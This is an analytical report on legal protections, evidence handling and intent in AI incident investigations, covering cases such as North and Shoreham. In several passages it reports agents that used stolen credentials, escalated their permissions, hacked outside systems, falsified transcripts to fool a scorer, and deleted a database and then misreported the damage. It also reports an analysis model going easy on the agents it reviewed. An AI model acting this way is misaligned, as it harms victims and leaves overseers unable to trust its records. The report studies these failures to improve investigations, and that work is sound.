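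Justice Marshall, one of the two dissenters, doubted that this would be enough. He expected prosecutors to meet the burden by simply asserting that their evidence was clean. He also thought even an honest prosecutor couldn't be sure that none of hundreds of investigators had passed on a lead. In his view, only transactional immunity gave a reliable guarantee.

### Testimony on live television

Eighteen years later, in Oliver North's case, a court set the burden so high that prosecutors have worried about it ever since. North, a member of President Reagan's National Security Council staff, had helped to sell weapons secretly to Iran and divert the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. In July 1987 Congress compelled him to testify under immunity, which he did for six days on live television. A separate prosecutor, the independent counsel, charged him with crimes from the same affair, and a jury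 convicted him on three counts in 1989.

The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Oliver L. North* (1990) set aside all three of North's convictions. The trial judge had checked that the prosecutor knew about his witnesses before North testified to Congress under immunity, but not whether North's testimony had changed what those witnesses said. The appeals court held that if a witness uses immunized testimony to refresh his memory, the government is using that testimony, even if everything he says is true.

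Robert McFarlane, a former national security adviser, is an example of this. He testified to Congress before North did, and asked to come back after hearing North's testimony. The second time, he revised parts of his account and recalled things he hadn't remembered before. He then testified at North's trial, though nobody had determined how much of his testimony came from hearing North's. The court sent the case back for a hearing that would go through the evidence witness by witness and, if necessary, line by line, but the independent counsel dropped the case instead.

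According to *Political Oversight and the Rule of Law*, a chapter of the independent counsel's report, the prosecutor's office had recorded what potential witnesses knew before North testified, which lawyers call "canning" their evidence. It had also shielded its staff from the broadcasts. The dissenting judge noted that North's lawyers couldn't point to a single instance of tainted testimony, but they didn't have to, because the burden was on the prosecutor.

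The same court later made the test more manageable. In September 2007, guards from the security company Blackwater shot at a crowd in Baghdad, killing 14 Iraqi civilians and wounding 20. Two days later, all 19 members of the team gave written statements on a State Department form that guaranteed prosecutors would not use the statements, or evidence derived from them, against the signer. Somebody leaked the statements to ABC News. A trial judge threw out the whole case because two guards who became important prosecution witnesses had read the coverage.

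The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Paul Alvin Slough* (2011) revived the case against four of the five defendants, holding that the trial judge should have separated the tainted parts of each witness's evidence from the rest. A witness who had read the leaked statements could normally still give untainted evidence about anything that appeared in none of them. The prosecutor could also use evidence he would have obtained anyway. A jury convicted three of the four of manslaughter in 2014, seven years after the shooting, and President Trump pardoned them in 2020.

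These cases show that protecting a witness can conflict with publishing quickly. If a safety report quotes the engineer's remark about the backup, her colleagues will read it within a day. A prosecutor who later calls them as witnesses against her may have to show which of their memories didn't come from the report. An AI inquiry that grants this kind of protection should therefore let adversarial investigators record the colleagues' accounts before it publishes anything that reveals hers. Warnings to other users can't wait for that, so they should describe the fault but not what she said.

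### Laws that protect safety statements

Witnesses who speak voluntarily need protection from a source other than the Fifth Amendment. In the US armed forces, that protection comes from a privilege that courts have recognised since 1963. After a serious crash, the Air Force runs two investigations. Witnesses in the safety investigation are not under oath and can be promised that their statements will be used only to prevent accidents. The second investigation gathers evidence for lawsuits and discipline, and its investigators have to interview the witnesses again.

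In *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963), the survivor of a bomber crash wanted the Air Force's safety report for his lawsuit against a manufacturer. The D.C. Circuit protected the witnesses' confidential statements but allowed the release of mechanics' factual findings about the wreckage. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court stopped companies from using a freedom-of-information request to get around the privilege. The military arrangement resembles running two separate AI inquiries from the first day.

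Staff at NASA's aviation reporting system read each report before removing the name. If a report describes a crime, they send it with the name attached to the Justice Department and the aviation regulator, so a pilot who admits to smuggling has confessed to the authorities by name. Reports of accidents go to the NTSB and the regulator. Only the remaining reports become anonymous. For an ordinary violation, the regulator waives the penalty only if the pilot acted inadvertently and filed the report within ten days, among other conditions.

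This works well for near misses, and a similar system could suit AI agents that break a rule without hurting anyone. It would not help the clinic's engineer if the loss of the records counted as an accident. She would also need to know whether it did before writing her report, and the AI field has no settled definition of an accident.

Under a 2005 American statute, what hospital staff report to a registered patient-safety organisation is generally privileged, although the patient's ordinary medical record is not. A prosecutor can ask a judge to examine the privileged material in private. The judge can release it for a criminal case only if it contains evidence of a crime, is material to the case, and is not reasonably available from any other source.

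The last condition would protect much of what an AI engineer says, because logs and messages usually show what the agent did. It would give the least protection to her statements about what she knew. If she never wrote down that she knew about the backup, her statement may be the only source, and a judge who also saw evidence of a crime could release it. Anyone who promises her protection under such a law would have to warn her of this to be honest with her.

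The NTSB promises witnesses less protection than its reputation suggests. The law keeps its reports out of civil lawsuits for damages, but the agency usually puts its interview transcripts in a public file. An NTSB for AI would have to add protections for witnesses, since the existing rules provide very little.

### The Shoreham film

An English court has shown how to apply a safety privilege item by item. On 22 August 2015 an old Hawker Hunter jet crashed onto a main road during an air show at Shoreham in Sussex, killing eleven people. The pilot, Andrew Hill, survived. The British safety investigator, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), held records of the accident. Sussex Police took about 330 statements of their own and also sought AAIB records, including what Hill had told the AAIB and film from inside the cockpit.

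The law protected all these records, including the film. In *Sussex Police v Secretary of State for Transport & Anor* (2016), the High Court had to decide whether the benefits of disclosure outweighed the harm to this and future safety investigations. It gave the police the film and refused everything else. According to IBTimes UK's *Shoreham air crash*, the judges said that disclosing the statements could have "a serious and obvious chilling effect".

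The AAIB can compel witnesses to answer, while a suspect can refuse to answer the police. If the police could obtain the AAIB's interviews, they would get answers they had no power to demand. Hill's camera would have recorded the same flight even if he had feared prosecution. Releasing its film therefore gives other pilots little reason to stay silent, though it might discourage them from carrying cameras. The film was also hard to replace, because the aircraft had no flight recorder.

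The police could prosecute without the statements. They charged Hill with eleven counts of gross negligence manslaughter and showed the film to the jury, which acquitted him in March 2019. Nobody outside the AAIB can say whether his statements would have helped either side.

Keeping control of the film proved harder. The High Court had ordered the police to return it after the trial, and they did, but they kept copies. The High Court's *Senior Coroner for West Sussex v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2022) records that the chief constable later accepted this was a serious breach and apologised. That case arose because a coroner also wanted to use the film. UK Inquest Law Blog's *A Coroner may not use protected material from an aircrash investigation* reports that she could not, even though a jury had already watched it in open court.

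An AI agent's log is much more like Hill's film than his statements, while the engineer's explanation of the log is like the statements. The comparison fails in one respect, because a company that expects the police to read its agents' logs could record less. This is another reason for a legal duty to keep them.

### The company and its lawyers

In the United States, only people have the right to refuse to incriminate themselves. The Supreme Court denied it to corporations in 1906 and ruled in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) that an employee who looks after a company's records must hand them over even if they incriminate him personally. EU and English law protect companies somewhat more. The European Commission can make a company supply documents and facts but cannot make it admit to breaking competition law, and English law lets companies claim the right in many cases.

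An American prosecutor can demand an AI company's logs, emails and internal incident reports without granting immunity to anyone. The main obstacle is lawyer–client privilege, which may cover the company's discussions with its lawyers but doesn't cover the underlying logs.

This privilege can easily mislead an employee. After a serious incident, the first person to question an engineer may well be a lawyer who calls the conversation privileged. The lawyer represents the company, and under the Supreme Court's 1981 decision in *Upjohn v. United States* the company controls the privilege. It can later give the lawyer's notes to prosecutors in the hope of a lighter penalty, and the engineer cannot stop it. Careful lawyers explain this at the start of the interview, but an anxious employee may not take it in.

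The interests of a company and its staff can diverge quickly. After the July hack, OpenAI might have found it convenient to argue that on-call staff had failed to pass on what they knew on 27 June. The staff might have answered that nobody had told them a message board for agents was dangerous. A single lawyer cannot make both arguments well. Anyone who might be blamed should have a separate lawyer, and the company should pay for that lawyer but not choose them.

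A private reviewer such as METR can offer even less. Under the immunity statute, only public bodies can grant immunity, so METR could not have offered it to the OpenAI staff it interviewed. A court issues the order for testimony to a court, a grand jury or Congress, and a federal agency can issue one for its own proceedings if the Attorney General approves. A private reviewer can honestly promise to leave out names, to keep no more notes than it needs, and to tell a witness if those notes are subpoenaed, unless a court forbids it. Calling this "protection" may lead the witness to think she has much more.

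### The OpenAI dismissals

Even full immunity covers only criminal cases. The D.C. Circuit noted in North's case that the privilege against self-incrimination does not extend to civil lawsuits, "disgrace in the community, or loss of employment". Few AI researchers expect to go to prison over an incident, so losing a job is probably the more realistic fear.

Three dismissals at OpenAI made that fear concrete. On 2 October 2026, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* reported that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni after an internal investigation. Some of the information had reportedly gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

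A week later, OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also called the matter a "significant breach of trust", as quoted in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). It did not say publicly what information they had mishandled.

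Korbak said OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further details. In an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. ABC News reported that Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

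Both accounts could be largely true. Somebody whose job is to talk to METR can still send it something that company policy forbids, and a company can enforce a real policy more strictly against people who annoy it. Outsiders can't tell what happened without seeing the messages and the policy. It also isn't public whether the messages concerned the July hack, or whether any of the three were among the nine researchers METR interviewed. So the dismissals don't prove that OpenAI punished anyone for helping a safety inquiry.

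The dismissals can still make other employees cautious. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's communication about their departure was discouraging open disagreement about safety. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) also reported this "chilling" effect. A researcher whom METR asks for an interview next year will remember that a colleague said he lost his job over communications with METR, and she will have no way to check whether he did something she would never do.

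None of the promises about criminal evidence would have helped the three, but employment law offers better models. The patient-safety statute forbids hospitals to punish staff for reporting in good faith to a patient-safety organisation. California's SB 53 protects some safety staff at AI companies who disclose serious dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list private reviewers like METR among the recipients. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway for "legitimate, independent reasons".

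This is close to the burden in *Kastigar*, except that it falls on the employer instead of the prosecutor, and it would suit a cooperative AI review. Before the interviews begin, the company and the reviewers should agree in writing what staff may share, and name someone who can settle doubtful cases within a day. If the company then dismisses a witness within, say, a year, it should have to satisfy an outside arbitrator, who could examine sensitive material in private, that her cooperation was not the reason. If OpenAI's account is accurate, this procedure would have helped the company too.

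### Confessing first

A guilty employee could try to exploit these promises. Suppose the colleague who took the rival's money asks for a safety interview on the first morning and describes the payment, the account it went to and the messages that arranged it. Under a bar on derivative use, the prosecutor may have to prove that every piece of evidence came from somewhere other than the confession.

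Past cases give this objection some support. *Political Oversight and the Rule of Law* reports that after the Watergate scandal, no immunized witness who refused to plead guilty was successfully tried and convicted. North testified at the trial of his former superior, John Poindexter, and claimed he couldn't separate his own memories from what he had heard Poindexter tell Congress. The trial judge thought North was lying to help a friend, but in *United States v. Poindexter* an appeals court reversed all five of Poindexter's convictions. A company could deliberately create the same problem by circulating a protected statement until every useful witness had read it.

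In all these cases, though, the government had compelled people to talk. If the guilty colleague would otherwise say nothing, the detectives lose little by being unable to use his confession. Their main loss is evidence they would have found without him but can no longer prove they would have found. They can greatly reduce that loss by collecting evidence before the interviews.

Much of the evidence in an AI incident can be preserved before anyone testifies. If somebody copies the logs, permissions and staff messages on the first day and records the time, no later confession can taint those copies. The independent counsel had to record and seal what dozens of officials remembered, while an AI company can preserve most of its factual record in an afternoon. Those copies may not show the payment, which went through a bank, and detectives who learn of it only from the confession may never be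 able to use it against him.

The protection doesn't cover lies, and under the federal statute it covers only the person who testified. Prosecutors could therefore use his confession against the rival that paid him, or against his employer if it was involved. The independent counsel advised Congress to look first for a less culpable person who could supply the same evidence. In the clinic case, that means talking to the engineer before offering anything to the colleague.

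A safety inquiry can protect most witnesses without granting formal immunity from derivative use. A law could bar the use of their statements in criminal, civil and disciplinary cases, and a firewall could keep the statements from detectives, who then couldn't use them to find other evidence. This is roughly what Shoreham achieved, and it spares the prosecutor a hearing like North's as long as nothing leaks. Formal immunity is justified when a witness refuses to talk and other customers will be in danger until somebody explains the fault. A prosecutor should decide whether to grant it, because he may lose a case as a result.

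### Notice at the switch

The officers in *Garrity* received accurate warnings that left them with no good option. A useful notice has to tell the witness what she can safely do. She needs a written notice before her first interview and another when the inquiry becomes adversarial, each short enough to read under stress.

| What the witness needs to know | Before the first safety interview | When a prosecutor takes over |
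|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | The safety inquiry, and whom it reports to | The detectives, and whether the safety inquiry is continuing |
| What happens to her statements | Which uses the law bars, and who could order their release | Which earlier statements keep their protection, who already has copies, and that new statements to detectives have none |
| Whether she must answer | Whether refusing could cost her job | Her right to silence, and that her employer cannot waive it |
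| Who advises her | The company's lawyer does not represent her | How to reach her own lawyer, and who pays |
| What no promise covers | Deliberate lies | Lies, and destroying evidence |

The second notice should also tell her that she doesn't have to repeat what she said on Monday. People who have confessed once often think there is no point in staying silent afterward. If she repeats her remark about the backup to a detective after a clear warning, the prosecutor can probably use the second version. She should therefore have at least a day to find a lawyer before the detectives question her, unless somebody is in immediate danger.

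The detectives should start their questioning from the beginning. If one of them opens with "You told my colleague you knew about the backup", he shows that the engineer's earlier statement reached him, and he may have made the engineer's answer unusable as evidence. The safety investigator can keep asking how the agent chose which folders to delete, and the original promise can still cover those answers. But the investigator should first warn the engineer that the detectives may ask a judge for the notes.

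## Which evidence may be shared, and who keeps it

Most of the evidence in the clinic case existed before anyone interviewed the engineer, and both the safety investigators and the detectives will want it. The usual principle in aviation is that safety and criminal investigators share factual records, while protected statements and the safety investigators' opinions stay behind the firewall. This works for flight recorders, which hold a fixed set of measurements of little value to a competitor. But AI records are bulkier and worth stealing, and the agent they describe can sometimes alter them.

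### Six kinds of evidence

The table applies the aviation principle to AI evidence. It assumes that someone outside both teams keeps the original copies.

| Evidence | From the safety inquiry to detectives | From detectives to the safety inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Run logs | Yes, complete | Yes, at once |
| Transcripts with the model's written reasoning | Yes, complete and unselected | Yes, at once |
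| Model weights | No copies; both teams test one sealed model | The same |
| Training data | Only what bears on a stated question | The same |
| Staff messages | No; detectives use their own warrant or subpoena | Yes, if they bear on a fault that could recur |
| The inquiry's own analysis | Not before publication, apart from raw test results | Detectives keep their theories but pass on any danger to others |

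Run logs, which list the agent's commands, permissions and times, are the simplest evidence to share. Both teams need them for most of their work. The clinic's logs contain patients' names, but whoever keeps the copies can replace the names with codes.

A transcript of the model's reasoning is more like a witness statement, though nobody promised anything to obtain it. The best argument for withholding it from detectives is that a developer who expects prosecutors to read its models' reasoning has a motive to penalise them in training for reasoning about cheating. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites research in which such penalties could lead a model to hide the behaviour. The transcripts would then mislead both inquiries. But withholding transcripts would deprive detectives of what is often the only record of why an agent acted. A rule against that kind of training seems better.

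Neither team needs its own copy of the weights, and nobody can take back a stolen copy. Investigators mainly need to run the model with the instructions and software used during the incident. In May 2025, a change to the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok made it bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. An investigator with only the weights would have missed the cause.

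Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the EU AI Act's graduated rule for giving sensitive material to the bodies that certify some high-risk systems before sale. These bodies get full access to the training data where their task requires it. They get the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after other means have failed, and subject to trade-secret law. Incident investigators could adopt the same test of necessity, but they will usually need to run the model before they need to read its training data.

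Staff messages from before the incident are factual records, however damaging. Detectives should still get them through a warrant or subpoena, because a court can limit the dates and people covered. A safety inquiry may have read messages far beyond those limits, and a prosecutor shouldn't be able to use the inquiry to avoid asking a judge. Messages that staff write after the incident are more difficult because they may repeat protected statements, as when an engineer tells a colleague in a chat what she told the safety investigator.

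The inquiry's analysis stays behind the firewall because it usually mixes facts with what people said in confidence. "The team set the permissions too wide because it was running late" is a conclusion, but it also reveals what the engineer said. In *Machin*, the 1963 bomber case, the court protected both confidential statements and the conclusions based on them. Detectives can have raw test results because these don't reveal what anyone said in confidence.

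### When a statement points to a record

The distinction between records and statements is much less useful when there are thousands of records. METR's reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts of the July hack. A detective who reads 50 of them at random has about a 4 per cent chance of seeing any particular one. If an engineer tells the safety inquiry which transcript matters, anyone who hears her can find it immediately.

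Giving detectives all 1,300 transcripts without the hint therefore helps them much less than it seems to. Giving them the hint as well would be derivative use of her statement. Even giving them only the 20 "most relevant" transcripts would reveal part of what she said without quoting her, so the table requires complete, unselected sets.

Detectives can avoid much of the problem by using searches that don't depend on testimony. OpenAI assembled most of METR's final set of transcripts by searching for mentions of the agents' main message board. Detectives could run similar searches and record the date, the search terms and why they chose those terms. If a search finds the important transcript, they can show that they found it without the engineer's help.

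Sometimes the detectives won't find the evidence. If the transcript reveals a fault that threatens other customers, the safety inquiry should warn those customers directly. If the evidence matters only to the prosecution, a judge could decide whether to release the hint, and the detectives may have to do without it.

### The first hour

Someone has to preserve the evidence before anyone can share it, and shutting down the agent first can destroy some of it. AI Investigations, a website maintained by an investigations practitioner, recommends that responders first revoke the agent's credentials, then disconnect it, then suspend it, and shut it down only as a last resort. The site also advises against immediately asking the agent why it acted as it did. A question adds new text to the session that investigators are trying to preserve.

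If the agent is still deleting patient files, stopping it comes first. Revoking its credentials will often do that while leaving its memory intact.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Ali Dehghantanha and Sajad Homayoun, 2026) ranks AI evidence by how quickly it disappears. The memory of the chips running the model comes first, since the next request may overwrite it. The full text in the model's context window, network traffic in transit and the host computer's memory come next. Logs, searchable document stores and the agent's saved records last longer. Weights and training data are the most stable.

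Investigators should collect the evidence they can reach in order from most to least fleeting, even if the stable evidence would be more informative. They can recover much of the most fleeting evidence only if somebody was already recording it. To prepare for the first hour, an AI company therefore has to decide months earlier what its systems will save.

Evidence copied late can be harder to trust, as the July hack shows. OpenAI copied the main message board on 20 July, a week after the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator permissions on the system that held the board, so they could probably have edited or deleted messages. METR thought it unlikely that they had materially changed the copy, but couldn't rule it out. A copy made on 13 July would have left less doubt.

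Whoever makes a copy should immediately calculate its hash, a short string of characters computed from the whole file. Changing even one character in the file produces a different hash, so investigators can check years later whether their copy has changed. American federal courts have accepted a qualified person's certificate of such a check since 2017, usually without live testimony. But a matching hash shows only that nobody has changed the file since the hash was calculated, and the log may already have been false by then.

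The company shouldn't be the only one keeping the evidence. An outside custodian, such as a court-appointed expert or a specialist firm that answers to neither inquiry, can hold the copies, give both teams identical sets and record every access. The hashes can reach the custodian within minutes, even if the files take days to transfer.

Model weights need stricter handling. The custodian could keep them encrypted, with the key split among the company, the custodian and a court so that any two parts can decrypt the weights but one alone is useless. The company couldn't block access by itself, and a thief who broke into the custodian's systems would get nothing usable. Cryptographers have known how to split a key this way since 1979.

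### What Article 73(6) requires

The AI Act makes part of this a legal duty. After reporting a serious incident, the provider of a high-risk system (usually its developer) must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, it must inform the competent authorities before investigating in a way that alters the system and may affect later evaluation of the causes, but it doesn't need their permission.

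The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "altering" broadly. Its examples include software updates and configuration changes to the parts involved, overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files. Another consideration is whether a change would make it harder to reconstruct the sequence of events.

On a strict reading, the duty begins only with the investigation that follows the report, and a company has up to 15 days to report most incidents. The company could also argue that an emergency repair on the first day is not an "investigation". The draft guidance addresses the second argument by requiring notice of any change that could harm the assessment, but guidance can't add much to the wording of a law.

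Article 73 is also narrow in scope. It covers only high-risk systems on the EU market, so it would almost certainly not have applied to OpenAI's research model, and an agent that merges dental files may not be covered either. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the postponement is limited to Chapter III of the Act. Article 73 is in another chapter and took effect on 2 August 2026, but it will have little to apply to until the classification rules start.

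The postponed chapter also contains the duties to build automatic logging into high-risk systems and to keep the logs. A company could therefore comply fully with Article 73(6) and still have very little evidence to preserve.

The notice may also go to an enforcer. If a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office now supervises the system and receives the incident reports, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That office can investigate the company for breaking the Act, so lawyers will probably write the notice as cautiously as the incident report.

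None of this has to delay a repair. In the clinic case, the company could seal a copy of the agent and its settings for investigators to study, notify the authorities, and then fix the version that other customers are using.

### Unequal access

Two honest teams can reach different conclusions because they saw different evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access. White-box investigators have the weights, training data and development records. Grey-box investigators have the logs, instructions and action records from the system in use. Black-box investigators have only the system's inputs and outputs.

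In one fictional example, a financial assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer traces the behaviour with high confidence to poisoned training examples. The firm using the assistant can rule out some other causes and reaches a finding with medium confidence. The regulator can show that the assistant behaves harmfully but not why, and then discovers that the developer has updated the model.

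A safety inquiry that works with the developer's staff may have white-box access while the detectives have only exported logs. If the teams then disagree, the detectives may mistake a gap in their evidence for a cover-up. Both teams should therefore state what access each finding rests on. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also want a verifiable, timestamped record linking each observed behaviour to the exact model version and settings that produced it, so that investigators know they are testing the right model. The AI Act does not yet define such a mechanism, and they describe their own workflow as a first scaffold, not yet tested across a body of real investigations.

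### How a filter team works, and fails

Even with good rules, some files will mix facts and confidences, and a filter team has to separate them. The team sends doubtful items to a judge and keeps a list of what it withheld and why. Its members never join either investigation. The witness's lawyer should have a chance to object before anything reaches the detectives, because they can't forget what they have already seen.

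American prosecutors have long used filter teams to keep conversations between suspects and their lawyers away from the trial team, with mixed results. In the case against Manuel Noriega, the former ruler of Panama, tapes of his conversations with his lawyers reached investigators. The Sixth Circuit cited that failure in 2006 when it refused to let a government team screen subpoenaed documents first. It compared the arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse, since the team works for the same government that wants the evidence.

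In 2019 another federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, stopped a government team from sorting the files of a Baltimore law firm. Agents had seized about 52,000 emails, and more than 99 per cent of them neither involved nor named the client under investigation. A magistrate judge had approved the team before hearing from the firm. The appeals court held that judges, not prosecutors' colleagues, must decide what is privileged.

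Judges can instead appoint an independent lawyer to sort the files. A judge did this in 2018 for files the FBI had seized from Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former personal lawyer, and the sorting took about four months. That would be far too slow for a safety inquiry into an agent that other customers are still using, so in an AI case the filter should delay only the evidence that goes to the detectives.

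The volume of material also makes mistakes likely. If an AI inquiry's files contain 5,000 protected passages and the team misses one in 200, the prosecutor receives 25 of them. One may be enough to start a dispute over whether the prosecutor's evidence is tainted. The best precaution is to give the team less to do. Interviewers can help by keeping their notes in a separate system and referring to log entries by number instead of pasting in extracts.

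### Falsified records

Sharing the factual record assumes that the record is accurate. In the July hack, METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of more than 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, at least 96 in all, so those transcripts did not match what the agents had done. All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious experiments aimed at the automated scorer, not at human investigators. But METR's automated search missed some falsifications that METR knew about, and a more skilful falsification would be designed to be harder to notice.

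Most transcripts also lacked a little of the agent's activity, partly because of system resets, and none gave the times of individual actions. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and METR saw no sign that it had. But a company under investigation can't authenticate its own records by vouching for them, particularly if its agents may have changed them without its knowledge.

A false record could harm both inquiries in the clinic case. According to the log, somebody used the engineer's account to widen the agent's permissions at ten past four. If the agent could write to that log, the entry may be false. A safety inquiry that trusted it might recommend better training for engineers and leave the real fault in place, while a detective might wrongly accuse the engineer. AI Investigations describes a 2025 case in which an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live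 database, wrongly claimed that nobody could restore it, and fabricated records. The site advises investigators to establish whether an agent could write to its own record.

The most useful check is to compare the agent's record with one the agent couldn't reach. Network equipment, a backup provider or the victim may have logged the same events. For example, Hugging Face reported that it cut the agents off on 13 July, and METR's analysis of the transcripts supported this. METR also picked 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the actions that had produced them. From this, it estimated that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of relevant activity on the board. It checked its estimated timings against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

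Spot checks have to be fairly large. If 7 per cent of transcripts contain a falsification, a random sample of 20 has about a 23 per cent chance of containing none. With 50, the chance falls below 3 per cent. Even then, the reader has to recognise a falsification when they see it.

The custodian's technicians should do this work once, before either team relies on the records, and give both teams the same results. Otherwise the safety report and the prosecution could rest on different versions of the same events. Emergency warnings can go out earlier, as long as they state that the checks are incomplete.

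### A suspect that reads the evidence

GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of METR's reading, had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR's analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the reviewers could only partly check them. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

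The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's account didn't make the deception clear. When METR asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, that agent suggested the first may have overstated how worrying the behaviour was, partly because other agents had approved it.

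METR did not catch the model lying but could not rule it out. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that the method "would fail catastrophically" if the models were scheming together. This is a strong objection, because the method is least reliable when investigators most need it. But METR could not have got through the transcripts in time without AI help.

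An inquiry can reduce the risk and still use AI help. It can use models from another developer, though models trained in similar ways may miss the same things. It can also add transcripts with known misconduct to the set under review and count how many the model flags. If it flags 45 out of 50, investigators can estimate that it misses roughly 10% of similar misconduct. People should read every passage that supports an accusation, with enough of the surrounding transcript to understand it.

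The AI-written summaries belong with the inquiry's analysis and should stay behind the firewall. Detectives should get the transcripts and analyze them independently, preferably with a different model. If they start from the inquiry's summaries, they may repeat its mistakes, and the choice of topics may reveal some of what witnesses said in confidence.

### Trade secrets and dangerous detail

Companies have good reasons to keep some evidence from the public. After the July hack, OpenAI removed details of how it had trained and used its research model, citing intellectual property. A competitor could exploit those details. METR also left out the names of some outside services that nobody had yet publicly connected with the incident. Naming a service might attract attackers before its owner had repaired it.

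Trade secrecy is a fairly weak reason for withholding evidence from investigators. In patent cases, American courts protect trade secrets by letting the other side's lawyers and experts read source code on a computer with no internet connection, under an order that forbids them to pass it on. Investigators could examine training records and model behaviour in the same way. If the company still objects, it should have to identify the item and explain its objection to a judge or the custodian, who can inspect the item before deciding. Otherwise, the company could too easily label an embarrassing message a trade secret.

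Dangerous technical detail needs tighter limits, because a working attack can do harm whoever holds it. Most detectives need to know that an agent broke into a system, when it did so and who had been warned, but they rarely need instructions for repeating the attack. A few cleared specialists can test the full attack and tell both teams what it does.

A defendant may need more than a description of the evidence. If a prosecutor says an engineer knowingly gave the agent a dangerous tool, the engineer's lawyer has to be able to question whether the tool was dangerous. American law on classified evidence offers a workable model. Since 1980, judges have been able to replace a secret document with a summary or an agreed statement of facts, but only if the defendant can defend herself substantially as well as with the original. If neither substitute is good enough and the government still refuses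 to disclose the document, the judge can dismiss the charge.

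## Whose intent counts: staff, company, user or model

Once investigators have records they can trust, they still have to decide whose intent to look for. In the clinic case, "evidence of intent" could refer to the engineer who widened the agent's permissions, the colleague who may have taken a rival's money, the AI company that sold the agent, whoever at the clinic typed the instruction, or the agent that deleted the backup.

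Identifying the responsible party often isn't enough to hold it accountable. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 incidents in a public database of AI failures. Many incidents drew few or no formal responses even though a large technology company had both built and run the system, while deepfakes by unknown people drew the strongest demands for new laws. The database relies on news reports, so its incidents are not a representative sample. Still, a protocol should state in advance whose intent counts, because the public may blame the wrong party or nobody.

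### Degrees of intent

American criminal law mostly grades intent using the scheme in the Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Courts also accept wilful blindness as a substitute for knowledge.

| State of mind | What a prosecutor has to show | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person wanted the result | A bribed employee tells an agent to destroy the clinic's records |
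| Knowledge | The person was practically certain of the result | An engineer has nothing against the clinic, but knows that the clean-up script she gives the agent will erase its backup |
| Wilful blindness | The person thought a fact highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it | A manager who suspects that an agent uses stolen passwords switches off the log that would show it |
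| Recklessness | The person knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignored it | A team leader restarts an agent after reading that it has been deleting backups |
| Negligence | The person should have noticed such a risk but didn't | An engineer gives an agent write access without checking what it can reach |

Serious crimes usually require at least recklessness, so liability depends heavily on what a person noticed. The engineer's remark, "I knew the agent could reach the backup", shows that she knew about the access, but not that she saw a real chance of deletion. If no agent had ever done such a thing, she was probably negligent at most. If she had heard of two earlier deletions, the same remark becomes evidence of recklessness.

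The Supreme Court set the current test for wilful blindness in a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*. A manufacturer had copied a competitor's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. An AI company would do something similar if it hired an outside tester and didn't mention that its agents had already found a way onto the internet. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from an American law firm, warns that the doctrine could apply to organisations that deploy very capable agents and deliberately avoid asking how they get results. A company that leaves transcripts unread only because there are too many to read is in a better position, because it isn't deliberately avoiding what they contain.

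### Staff: a deliberate act or an accepted risk

Investigators can't tell from an agent's log whether the person who widened the permissions was a bribed saboteur or an engineer in a hurry, because both would leave the same entry. Evidence that someone intended harm usually comes from outside the AI system, such as a bank payment or a message to a rival. To show that an engineer accepted a known risk, investigators need the warnings she received, the approvals she gave and some idea of what her colleagues normally did.

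Accepting a known risk is reckless only if the risk is unjustifiable, and AI companies have good reasons for running some dangerous tests. According to Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own*, removing a model's guardrails is the standard way to measure how well it can hack, much as engineers might remove a car's brakes for a crash test. The article concludes that OpenAI's test wasn't criminally reckless, partly because the company had tried to contain the models. But the article appeared within days of OpenAI's announcement, before the company disclosed that its responders had seen agents using a message board on 27 June. Its argument is a fair defence of the decision to run the test, but a much weaker one of restarting the tests on 7 July.

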